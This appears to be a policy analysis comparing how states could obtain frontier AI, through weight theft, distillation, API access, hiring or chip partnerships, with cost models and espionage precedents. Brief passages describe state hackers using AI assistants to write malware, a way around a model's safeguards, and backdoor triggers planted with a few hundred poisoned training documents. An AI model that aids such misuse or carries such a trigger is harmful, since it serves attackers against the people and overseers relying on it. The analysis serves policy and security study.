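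So the stolen data didn't let China catch up quickly. But this doesn't show that imitation "no longer saves time or money", as Gilli and Gilli claim in their summary, because nobody knows how long China would have taken without the data. The political scientist Robert Farley also objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the United States remained unrivaled. That defends their claim about catching up with the leader, but a fighter ten years behind the best American one can still beat the older aircraft that most air forces fly. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published the original article.

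### How far weights resemble blueprints

Gilli and Gilli wrote in The Washington Post that military technologies are "not plug-and-play". Model weights very nearly are, because a weight file is the finished product rather than a blueprint for making it.

Complexity and tacit knowledge matter much less for running stolen weights than for copying a fighter jet. Even a frontier model's developers understand only a little of how its parameters work together, yet they can still run it.

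A state that stole a finished machine used to have a lot left to build, whereas a state that has a weight file can duplicate it in hours. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. Its engineers took one apart and copied it piece by piece, and their version first flew in 1947.

The closest precedent for stolen weights is probably the IBM software used in the Soviet bloc's Ryad program. The software could run unmodified on any compatible computer, but the bloc had to spend years building compatible computers. A state that steals weights today can usually run them on chips it already owns or can buy, and adapting them to a different chip is a far smaller job than creating a computer industry.

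Chips play the role in AI that uranium played for the bomb, and Washington has tried to control the supply of both. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments looked for it, but the most advanced chips come from a few factories.

Stolen weights seem to lose their value faster than the stolen bomb design did. A bomb built in 1949 could still destroy a city in 1959, so the two or three years that theft saved Stalin had lasting value. A stolen model falls behind newer ones within months, though what the state does with it in that time may have lasting effects.

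### Which case fits which route

The East German and stealth fighter cases are the best precedents for stealing algorithmic insights, because in both the spies brought home information that engineers then had to understand and apply. The East German results suggest that stolen methods will help a country like China, which is close to the frontier, much more than one with no experienced developers. Stolen weights, by contrast, add the most for a state that is far behind. Liang Mong-song's work at SMIC is a better precedent for hiring researchers than any of the thefts.

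The Soviet bomb project resembles stealing a complete training recipe and then training the model oneself. A state that did this would still have the most expensive part left to do, and it might follow the American recipe even when its own researchers had a better idea, as Soviet physicists followed the American bomb design for a while.

Ryad is most like distillation. In both cases, the copier starts from a product already on the market and has to start again when the leader releases a new one, though a distiller can do this much faster than Ryad's builders could. A state that relies on downloaded models also depends on someone else's releases.

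East Germany's falling patent applications suggest a risk in any of these routes, including stealing weights. A government that expected to steal a new model every year might see little reason to pay for training its own. If the developer then improved its security, the government would have an aging model and a team with no experience of building one.

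## Which route is best for which kind of state?

The best route depends on what the state already has and what it wants a model for. The table below compares the routes and adds one more, in which a state buys chips and data centers from a friendly supplier under an agreement between governments.

| Route | Lag behind the best model on sale | Time to first use | Cost | Chips (H100-equivalents) | What others can still withhold |
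|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | None at first; ahead if the model is unreleased | A year or more | $50 million to $200 million per success | 200 for 500 AI workers | Newer models |
| Downloading an open model | 3 to 6 months | Days | Free, plus about $800,000 for servers | 200 for 500 AI workers | Newer models |
| API access | None, except for blocked uses | Same day | About $25 per million tokens | 0 | Everything, overnight |
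| Distillation | 2 months at best | About 2 months | Around $10 million for a huge campaign | 200 for ten days, plus running the model | The next teacher |
| Learning methods, hiring | Depends on the state's chips | Months | From a $5,000 bribe to $1 billion for ten stars | 29,000 for 100 days | Newer methods |
| Building | 3 to 6 months for China | Years for a newcomer | $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion for chips | 72,000 to 119,000 | New chips |
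| Partnership | Depends on what the state does with the chips | About 2 years per data center | $1.75 billion for 35,000 chips | The supplier provides them | New chips and hosted models |

The estimated price of theft is based on a $10 million operation with a 5% to 20% chance of success. RAND allows a year for an operation of that size, so theft is slow even though copying the weights takes only weeks.

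A state that steals a model spends tens of millions of dollars more than one that downloads a model of the same size, and risks exposure, to gain a lead of a few months. Downloading is the only route in the table without a very bad entry.

API customers can use the newest models without a lag, but only for work the developer is willing to sell. For example, a hacking unit without approval for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 has to use Fable 5 with its safeguards, or a weaker model. Distillers can get within two months of the frontier only if they start on release day, and even then they are further behind on long tasks.

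### What a supplier can offer and take back

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an example of the partnership route. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024 on condition that G42, the country's state-run AI company, cut its ties with Chinese technology firms. The UAE signed a broader agreement with the Trump administration in May 2025. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that the UAE promised to invest in American data centers and align its security rules with Washington's.

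The chips arrived slowly. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year, but in November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy at most 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). By July 2026, G42 had received only a first batch, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

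That month, the US dropped most of its license requirements. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and the armed forces buy advanced AI chips without a license. It also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. But the approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply again unless they have become American companies by then. The UAE bought chips to become less dependent on foreign AI companies, but this condition could lead to its national champion being owned by Americans.

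Access to a model is easier to cut off than chips are to take back. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. It believed the government was reacting to what Anthropic considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards.

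More than 100 "trusted" American organizations got Mythos 5 back first, around June 27 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Other customers began to regain access on July 1, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The 19-day interruption did little damage because Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable 5 had been on sale for less than two weeks, but a year without any American model would be far more serious.

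### China has good labs but too few chips

China uses nearly every route at once. Its companies build their own models, distill American ones, recruit from American labs, and use imported, rented and smuggled chips. They can also apply to buy some American chips. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for those chips.

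China's main route is to build its own models, and methods are probably the most useful thing it could steal to help. Suppose a Chinese lab has 50,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. If American methods made those chips 1.3 to 2.4 times as useful, the lab would gain as much as it would by adding 15,000 to 70,000 H100-equivalents. Those would cost $300 million to $1.4 billion, if China could buy them. The low end seems more likely, because Chinese methods may already be nearly as good as American ones.

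China could also use stolen weights widely, since running 100,000 AI workers would take only about 1.4% of its computing power. An unreleased model would be a much better target than a public one, because China's own models would soon match the public one.

The public evidence fits this ranking. In a report on late 2025, quoted in Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*, Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state hacking groups. The frequent attempts to extract Google's models came from private companies and researchers. But Google may have missed attacks by skilled spies, who would try to avoid detection.

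### North Korea, Russia and Iran have hackers but few chips

Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, runs language models on its own machines, according to the South Korean security company Genians. The group uses Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, free programs often used to run small models on a personal computer. The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* reports that the setup sends no data to outside services and that the group used it to analyze stolen documents.

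Genians thinks Kimsuky is still building its skills. If the group is mostly running small models, it hasn't yet made full use of what it can download for free. It would need more chips and better engineering to get much use out of a stolen frontier model.

North Korean hackers also use American models online. One group asked Google's Gemini for technical help "multiple days a week", according to CyberScoop, and had it write new malware when an operation got stuck. Another used it to research jobs and salaries at security and defense companies. An Iranian group used it to study targets. In nearly all cases, Gemini was one of many tools the hackers used.

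Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, describes a suspected North Korean group that broke into cryptocurrency organizations and abused the AI coding assistants installed there. An attacker who can do this doesn't need their own AI account or chips for the work the assistant does.

Similarly, Russia's state hackers have used Claude against targets in Ukraine, and its military developers adapt Chinese open models. Russia is probably the most likely of the three to succeed in stealing weights, but it too would struggle to find enough chips to use them widely.

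Theft makes sense for these three states mainly when a small, elite unit needs only about 80 B300s. Open models are the better choice for almost everything else. The three states also have less to lose from exposure than most countries because they are already under heavy sanctions.

### The Gulf states can buy what they need

If each chip approved in November 2025 counts as one B300, G42 and Humain were each cleared to buy 35,000 B300s, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. That is within the range a state needs to build and use one frontier model a year. The 35,000 B300s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days with the best methods, or about 100 days with methods a year out of date.

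Once the chips arrive, experienced staff may be harder to find. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Many of those educated abroad could leave if the UAE became too dangerous.

The war with Iran could make the UAE a less attractive place to build data centers. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and some of Amazon's servers there were still offline in August, having gone down in early March. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less time than in the United States. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, somewhat higher building costs and war insurance would probably make a data center in the UAE a worse investment than one in America.

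Most of the Gulf's new deals apply existing technology. G42 is working on banking tools with Spain's Santander, for example, and Saudi Aramco is developing industrial uses of AI with IBM. Bought or downloaded models are good enough for such work.

The Gulf states have the least reason to steal weights, because they could lose their chips if they were caught. The UAE's favorable treatment already depends on American politics. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connects the July rule with the country's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran. Congress changed hands in November, which Just Security had expected to bring more scrutiny. The Gulf also relies heavily on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, wrote in November that turmoil at the company threatened to complicate the region's plans.

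But someone else might steal weights in the Gulf. American companies can run frontier models in Emirati data centers, where the US government now has less visibility and legal authority. Just Security also warned that the July rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of those data centers. The worldwide November rule on remote access seems to have closed much of that gap.

### US allies should keep a spare model

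An ally can usually buy access to the best public models, and sometimes it helps test one before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model went on sale. Such testing is probably the closest a foreign government can come to using an unreleased model without stealing it.

The June order made no exception for allies. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) described the shock it caused in the technology industry. Canadian users had access again by July 2, according to *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban* (Riehl, 2026), but in June they could not have known how long the ban would last.

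An ally can protect itself cheaply against a ban by keeping a downloaded model ready on its own servers. The two servers that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs could work on about 270 tasks at once, at 6 GB of memory per task. A government that didn't trust a Chinese model could use Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months further behind. Stealing an American model would give the same protection, but if the theft were exposed, it could damage defense and intelligence ties worth far more than the model.

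### How the goal changes the ranking

| Goal | China | North Korea, Russia, Iran | Gulf states | US allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday government work | Its own models | Open models | API access or open models | API access |
| A cyber operation this month | Its own models, or API access under false names | Open models, or API access under false names | Open models | API access, with restricted models if approved |
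| Parity in AI research | Building, with stolen or hired methods | Out of reach | Building, with bought chips and hired staff | Building, for the few that could afford it |
| Denying a rival its lead | Stealing unreleased weights and methods | Passing stolen weights to others | Little reason to try | Little reason to try |

Theft is the worst choice for everyday work, because cheaper routes are already good enough. It also can't help with a cyber operation this month unless the state has already stolen the weights. Otherwise, the state has to choose between API access, which may expose the operation, and an open model, which is private but weaker. API access is likely to be worth the risk only against a well-defended target.

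Stolen weights look most attractive to a state that wants parity in AI research, but such a state also needs a lot of chips. In Tadepalli's simple model of research speed, a state with as much research labor as the leader but a fifth of its computing power would work at

0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48

times the leader's speed. Suppose both sides then have a model that can do the research itself. AI researchers run on chips, so the state now has only a fifth of the labor too, and its speed falls to

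0.2^0.55 × 0.2^0.45 = 0.2

times the leader's. If the leader needs four months to develop its next model, the state would need about eight months in the first case and 20 in the second. In practice, people would still do some of the work, and the thief would be much faster than it was without the model. But the more research AI can do by itself, the harder it is for a thief with few chips to keep up with the developer.

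A state that wants to deny a rival its lead doesn't have to overtake it. Regular access to the rival's unreleased models and methods would let the state narrow the gap and see how far ahead the rival was, which might calm a government that had feared a larger lead. But if the rival discovered the theft, it might rush to build its next model and leave less time for safety testing.

North Korea has less to lose diplomatically than most states, so it could try to hurt an American developer by publishing the developer's weights. But the developer would still have its chips, methods and next model, while other countries, including North Korea's enemies, would get the published model for free.

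### Combining the routes

A stolen model makes an excellent teacher for distillation. The thief can see its full reasoning and the probability it gives to every token, and the developer can't ban the thief or tamper with the answers.

The thief does have to generate those answers on its own chips. A server of eight B300s that runs 50 AI workers, each producing 50 tokens a second, produces 2,500 tokens a second. Generating the 302 billion tokens that Alibaba may have collected from Claude would take

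302 billion / 2,500 ≈ 121 million seconds ≈ 1,400 server-days,

or two weeks on 100 servers. Those servers would cost $40 million, several times what Alibaba would have paid for the same number of tokens through the API. A stolen teacher is therefore worth the trouble mainly for a model that nobody can buy, or for skills that safeguards block. A state with few chips could also use it to train a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

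Researchers hired from the developer would make stolen weights more useful. They might know how to run the model efficiently and how to adapt it without damaging its abilities. If they cut the setup time from three months to one, the state's advantage would last two months longer.

Other combinations of state and route work badly. A Gulf state that stole weights would endanger its chip supply, and a US ally that did so would endanger its access to newer models. China could also lose access to some American chips, but it has less to lose because the US already restricts its purchases.

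### Could a state with few chips sell what it stole?

A state that can't run a stolen model at scale might sell it to one that can. Banerjee guesses that it would sell for $100 million or more, which would be a lot of money for North Korea. At $50,000 each, $100 million would buy 2,000 B300 chips, enough to run about 12,500 AI workers, but North Korea would have to find a supplier willing to break sanctions.

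A buyer would want to test the model before paying, and the seller could allow this through a temporary connection. But the seller couldn't guarantee that the buyer would be the only one, since it could keep a copy and sell others. The buyer could also pass copies on. More customers would increase the chance that the developer found out. The price would also collapse once the developer released a better model.

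It might also be hard to find a state that would benefit much from stolen weights. China has the chips but would gain only a few months over its own models. Russia has no frontier model, but it is also short of chips.

North Korea could instead give China the weights in return for the use of Chinese computers. North Korean hackers could then run the model on a larger scale, but China could see what they were doing and cut them off at any time.

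## Do the cheaper routes weaken the claim that states would pay any price?

A state that can download a good model for free has less reason to steal a better one. Banerjee raises this objection about buyers of stolen models, arguing that if open models are only a couple of months behind, frontier weights "aren't that valuable on the margin". The same applies to a state that steals weights. Frontier AI may be worth an enormous amount to it, but by stealing it gains only the difference in value between the stolen model and the best one it could have had anyway.

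Suppose frontier AI is worth $20 billion a month to a government, and a model six months behind, which it can get without stealing, is worth $18 billion. Stealing the frontier model then adds $2 billion a month, and the government should use that figure to decide how much to spend on spies.

### The most a state should pay

Theft can also fail. If an operation costs *C*, has a chance *p* of success and would add value *A*, the state can expect to gain

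*p* × *A* − *C*.

This is positive only if *C* is less than *p* × *A*, so the highest price worth paying is the chance of success times the added value. With $2 billion a month, a lag of six months and a 30% chance of success, that comes to

0.3 × (6 × $2 billion) = $3.6 billion.

The price has a limit, then, but the limit is well above the $1 billion that RAND allows for a top-priority operation by a leading state. An operation of that size would stop being worthwhile only if the lag fell below

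$1 billion / (0.3 × $2 billion) ≈ 1.7 months.

An operation at RAND's next level down costs up to $10 million. With a one-in-five chance of success, it is worth attempting if the weights would add more than $50 million in value, which this state would gain in less than a day. Such a cheap theft would be pointless only if open models were almost as good as frontier models.

The risk of exposure is a better deterrent. When pricing an operation, a state should include the chance of getting caught multiplied by the damage that would follow. If a Gulf state had a one-in-five chance of exposure and stood to lose $1.75 billion worth of chips, that risk would add $350 million to the cost of its $10 million operation.

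### An advantage that shrinks

The $3.6 billion limit is based on every month of the lead being equally valuable. But the lead shrinks to nothing over the six months as the state's other options improve. If the lead's value shrinks in proportion, the average month is worth $1 billion rather than $2 billion, and the limit falls to $1.8 billion.

The length of the lead then matters twice, because a longer lead is worth more each month and also lasts longer. At $2 billion a month for a six-month lead, each month of lead is worth a third of a billion dollars per month. A lead that starts at *L* months averages *L*/2 and lasts *L* months, so its total value in billions of dollars is

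*A* = 1/3 × *L*/2 × *L* = *L*²/6.

The table changes one input at a time from the original case.

| Change | Highest price, constant value | Highest price, shrinking value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Lead of 3 months | $1.8 billion | $450 million |
| Lead of 9 months | $5.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 10% chance of success | $1.2 billion | $600 million |
| 60% chance of success | $7.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
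| Six-month lead worth $500 million a month | $900 million | $450 million |
| Six-month lead worth $10 billion a month | $18 billion | $9 billion |

If a stolen model's value shrinks over time, a $1 billion operation is worth its cost only if the model starts at least about 4.5 months ahead of China's own. Recent measurements put China three to six months behind in general ability, so spending that much on a model already on sale would be a close call. An unreleased model three months more advanced would have a lead of six to nine months, which would justify spending $1.8 billion to $4.1 billion. A month of setup would shorten any of these leads by a month.

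Both versions are too simple in other ways. A large operation can take years, so the state has to guess how far behind it will be when the weights arrive. The benefit may also come all at once. If the state used a stolen model to find a way to read a rival's encrypted messages, it would keep what it learned after the model was out of date. The $2 billion figure is also invented. Nobody has published a good estimate of what a month at the frontier is worth to a government, and the true value could easily be ten times higher or lower.

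### Could a stolen researcher be worth any price?

Situational Awareness gives the best-known reply to the objection, arguing that a stolen model able to do AI research by itself could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one.

A lasting gain would justify a much higher price. If the theft permanently puts a state's own models three months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, the gain is worth $1 billion a month at the same rate as before, or $60 billion over five years. A 30% chance of that is worth $18 billion, ten times the limit for a six-month lead that shrinks.

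The gain lasts only if the state can keep building on it. A state that goes back to downloading foreign models after a year will end up where it would have been anyway.

States would pay practically any price for AI only if it determines which of them survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes two conditions for this. Artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything, would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual gain. It would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Katzke and Futerman don't argue that either will happen. They take these assumptions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and argue that if they hold, the race is extremely dangerous.

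A government that believed all this would think $3.6 billion was absurdly little. But its budget would still be limited, and any money it spent on stealing weights couldn't go to chips, researchers or protecting its nuclear forces. Even if it would pay any price to survive, the next billion might do more good elsewhere.

### Some routes make theft more valuable

The objection also depends on the other routes replacing theft. Open models do, because they give the state something similar to what it would steal, but chips make theft more worthwhile, because with more of them the state can use a stolen model more widely.

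Suppose an AI worker running on a stolen model is worth $1,000 a month more than one running on a free model. A state that can run 500 workers gains $500,000 a month. To gain $2 billion a month, a state would need two million workers, which would take about 320,000 B300 chips, or well over a quarter of China's computing power. A state with fewer chips could gain that much only from exceptional uses such as codebreaking.

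Distillation gives a state a better model of its own, which reduces the added value of theft. But CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that American servers generate the data, which frees Chinese chips for other uses. China could use those chips to run a stolen model. The reduction in the value of theft is probably the larger effect. In the version with a shrinking value, halving the lead cuts the value of theft to a quarter, and a state would need four times as many chips to make up for it.

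A break-in can yield more than weights. Lohn (2026), a Georgetown University researcher, told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that American AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them more tempting targets. Lohn also expects companies to digitize more of their employees' know-how as they reorganize around AI agents, so hackers will be able to copy knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads. If one intrusion yields a model, the methods behind it and a list of unpatched flaws, the state should compare the intrusion's cost with the value of all three. This fits Aschenbrenner's original claim, which was about the price of infiltrating the labs.

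### Do large governments bother to calculate?

A billion dollars is not much to a great power. China's official defense budget for 2025 was about $245 billion, so even the largest operation RAND describes, spread over several years, would be a tiny share of it. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to stop China from trying, but being able to afford theft doesn't show that it is worth the money.

Money may not be the main constraint. For its top level of attacker, RAND assumes about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, and no country has many such people. A spy agency that assigns them to an AI lab has to take them off military or diplomatic targets.

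Fear could matter more than any of these calculations. Katzke and Futerman write that if superintelligence could give one state a decisive military advantage, rivals would see its development as an existential threat that justified espionage and even military intervention. Leaders who felt that way might approve an operation without estimating what six months were worth.

China has not so far behaved like a state that would pay any price for frontier AI. In April 2026, Lohn warned against assuming that China shares America's fixation on the best possible model. Lohn thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with cheaper models that are good enough. China's internet filters block American AI services, and that spring Beijing was holding back its companies' purchases of American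 chips.

A government that would pay any price for frontier AI would be unlikely to turn down legal chips, though Beijing may be accepting weaker AI now to gain a stronger position later. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 could also change its priorities.

Lohn also thinks China's leaders worry about hidden triggers in foreign models. Researchers have found that as few as 250 planted documents in a model's training data can create one. A stolen model could contain such a trigger, so a military would have to look for one before trusting the model with anything important.

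### What does all the distillation show?

Chinese companies have put a lot of effort into distilling American models, while no one has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen frontier weights. There are at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft is unnecessary | Little effort to steal models already on sale, and more interest in ones nobody can buy | Chinese models are only months behind, but spies do target the labs |
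| Theft is too hard | Failed attempts, and thefts when security lapses | Assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, too weak to stop a capable state |
| Theft has happened in secret | Chinese government systems better than any public Chinese model, or sudden progress that chips and distillation can't explain | None so far, and China's military is still shopping for DeepSeek |

The security ratings make the second explanation look the weakest, but they measure defenses rather than outcomes. A company with mediocre defenses may have been lucky, or may have caught intruders without saying so.

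China's military would have little reason to buy DeepSeek for hacking practice if it had a stolen frontier model. But an intelligence agency that had one might not share it with ordinary military units, for fear that somebody would reveal the theft.

Constantin describes recent signs of espionage. Someone planted a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. OpenAI now has "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to watch for threats among its staff. But a listening device picks up plans and methods and can't copy a weights file of several terabytes. The fake applicants may want a salary rather than secrets, as North Korean IT workers often do.

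Companies run the distillation campaigns, so the campaigns are limited evidence about governments. DeepSeek can open thousands of false accounts, but it probably can't mount an operation that needs 100 specialists for a year. It would distill American models whether or not Chinese spies were trying to steal them. CNAS argues that distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping these companies. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth its low price, but it isn't evidence of how much the Chinese state would spend to steal weights.

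The most plausible explanation is that theft has been possible but only moderately attractive. Lohn says China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, when the best models began to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. If that is right, attempts to steal unreleased models should become more common, even as Chinese companies continue to distill the ones on sale.

### What happens when one route closes

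Stolen weights become more valuable as the other routes get worse, and the US government and American developers are now restricting several of those routes.

Lohn applies this argument to models that developers hold back. Outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos in April, so if China wanted to know what the model could do, it would "have to steal it". By the shrinking-value formula, a state four months behind the models on sale should pay up to $800 million for one of them, and up to $2.45 billion for a withheld model that is three months ahead of those. Withholding a model keeps it from distillers and ordinary criminals, but makes its weights a better target for the few states that might be able to steal them.

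Blocking distillation would also make stealing weights more attractive if it set Chinese companies back, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk report. Protecting weights better would probably make distillation more attractive, since CNAS notes that American companies have spent heavily on protecting their weights and that distillation bypasses those defenses completely.

The size of the effect depends on how much Chinese companies need distillation, which is disputed. CNAS takes China's lack of an industry selling expert-made training data as a sign of dependence. Interconnected notes the same gap but expects Chinese companies to fill it. Chinese labs have tried local data suppliers and found the quality poor, but the business is easy to enter and far simpler than making advanced chip machinery. If the labs lost access to American models' answers, their demand for data would draw in suppliers.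 An article in War on the Rocks also expects an end to distillation to slow Chinese progress rather than stop it. It credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown.

If they are right, closing this route would lengthen China's lag by a few months at first, but the effect would then shrink. A theft that takes a year to prepare might deliver the weights just as the Chinese companies recovered.

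Toner worries instead that a campaign against distillation could use up people and money that companies need for other threats, such as hackers and disloyal employees. A developer that moved its best security staff from guarding weights to checking customers would make theft easier just as it was becoming more attractive.

Cutting off chips has two opposite effects. It slows a state's own training, so the state falls further behind and a stolen model is worth more. But it also leaves the state with fewer chips to run that model. If a state had half as many chips for running AI, each month of lead would be worth half as much. In the shrinking-value version, the lead would then have to grow from 6 months to

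6 × √2 ≈ 8.5 months

before theft was worth as much as it had been. Moderate limits on chips could therefore make theft less attractive to a state that wants to use AI widely. They would do little to discourage a hacking unit that needs only 80 chips. Stolen training methods also become more tempting when chips are scarce.

CNAS wants the government to keep the chip controls while it fights distillation, because a chip shortage limits how much distilled data China can train on and how widely it can use the resulting models.

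Companies can also respond to a chip shortage without espionage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that DeepSeek adapted with better memory management and synthetic data. Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips abroad. Now that Washington has restricted those rentals, the next year will be a better test of whether a chip shortage leads to more theft.

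### Making theft cost more than building

Brundage says a practical goal for defenders is to make stealing weights cost much more than recreating them. He argues that security has worked this way for nuclear weapons, since a country that wants a bomb is better off building one than trying to steal it.

The price rule gives a version of this goal. Suppose a state could build an equally good model just as quickly for *B*, and would do so if theft failed. Trying theft first costs *C*, plus *B* if the attempt fails, which happens with chance 1 − *p*. That is cheaper than building straight away only if

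*C* + (1 − *p*) × *B* < *B*, or *C*/*p* < *B*.

The average cost of a successful theft is *C*/*p*, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At today's security it might be $50 million to $200 million, while the chips alone for building a frontier model cost $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion. Defenders are far from Brundage's goal. If security improved until a $1 billion operation had only a one-in-twenty chance of success, the average would be $20 billion, and almost any state able to build its own model would do that instead.

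This comparison doesn't apply to a state that can't build its own frontier model. North Korea has no realistic way to train one, so it would care only about whether the weights were worth the operation to steal them.

Brundage thinks the goal is achievable for weights. Researchers and customers can use a model through controlled connections, and nobody should be able to move the weights out of a data center without several people's approval. He would apply the strictest rules to a few very sensitive models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that closing every avenue to the most capable states could take years of extreme effort, weaken a country's AI industry and drive away the foreign researchers it depends on. It recommends stopping terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead.

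Aschenbrenner quotes the estimate of a security expert that falls between these views. Even after an all-out effort by the companies alone, China would probably succeed if the weights were its top priority, and only something close to a government project could bring its chances down to single digits. In the original case, a $1 billion operation stops paying when the chance of success falls below

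$1 billion / $12 billion ≈ 8%.

So security doesn't have to be perfect to deter a government that weighs its options before stealing weights. But it may have to be better than a company will pay for, since the rest of the country would bear much of the harm from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do more, according to Mehta.

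If developers managed to protect their weights, spies would probably go after their methods instead, which RAND considers far harder to contain. A state could use the same hackers and informants to steal the methods.

### Would secure weights speed up the race?

More worryingly, better security could give both sides in a race to build advanced AI more reason to hurry. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short lead and losing is less of a disaster. Secure weights make the lead last longer, which makes winning more valuable and losing worse.

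For example, suppose the leader expects to be a year ahead, and each month is worth $2 billion. If there is a 30% chance that the rival steals the model on the first day, the lead is worth an average of

0.7 × 12 × $2 billion = $16.8 billion.

With perfect security, it is worth $24 billion, or 43% more. No one knows how much faster a government would race for that extra value, and companies already race hard for commercial reasons.

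Other writers expect theft itself to intensify the race. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could erase what may be years of advantage and make the competition worse. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a lead of one or two years has time to pause and make its AI safe, but may feel it has none if a theft cuts that lead to a month or two.

Both effects could be real, because they come at different stages. Good security makes winning matter more while the two sides are still competing for the lead, and a later theft removes the winner's safety margin. The second danger seems more serious if the model can already speed up AI research, because mistakes made in a hurry would then be harder to undo.

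Better security could also lead a rival to consider sabotaging or attacking the data centers instead of stealing from them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. A rival that expected to steal the result might think it could still win, and better security could take away that hope.

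*AI Security Priorities* suggests that chips and servers designed to prevent weight theft could also let countries verify each other's promises about which models they run and who can access them. A rival that could check those promises would have less to fear from a model it couldn't steal.
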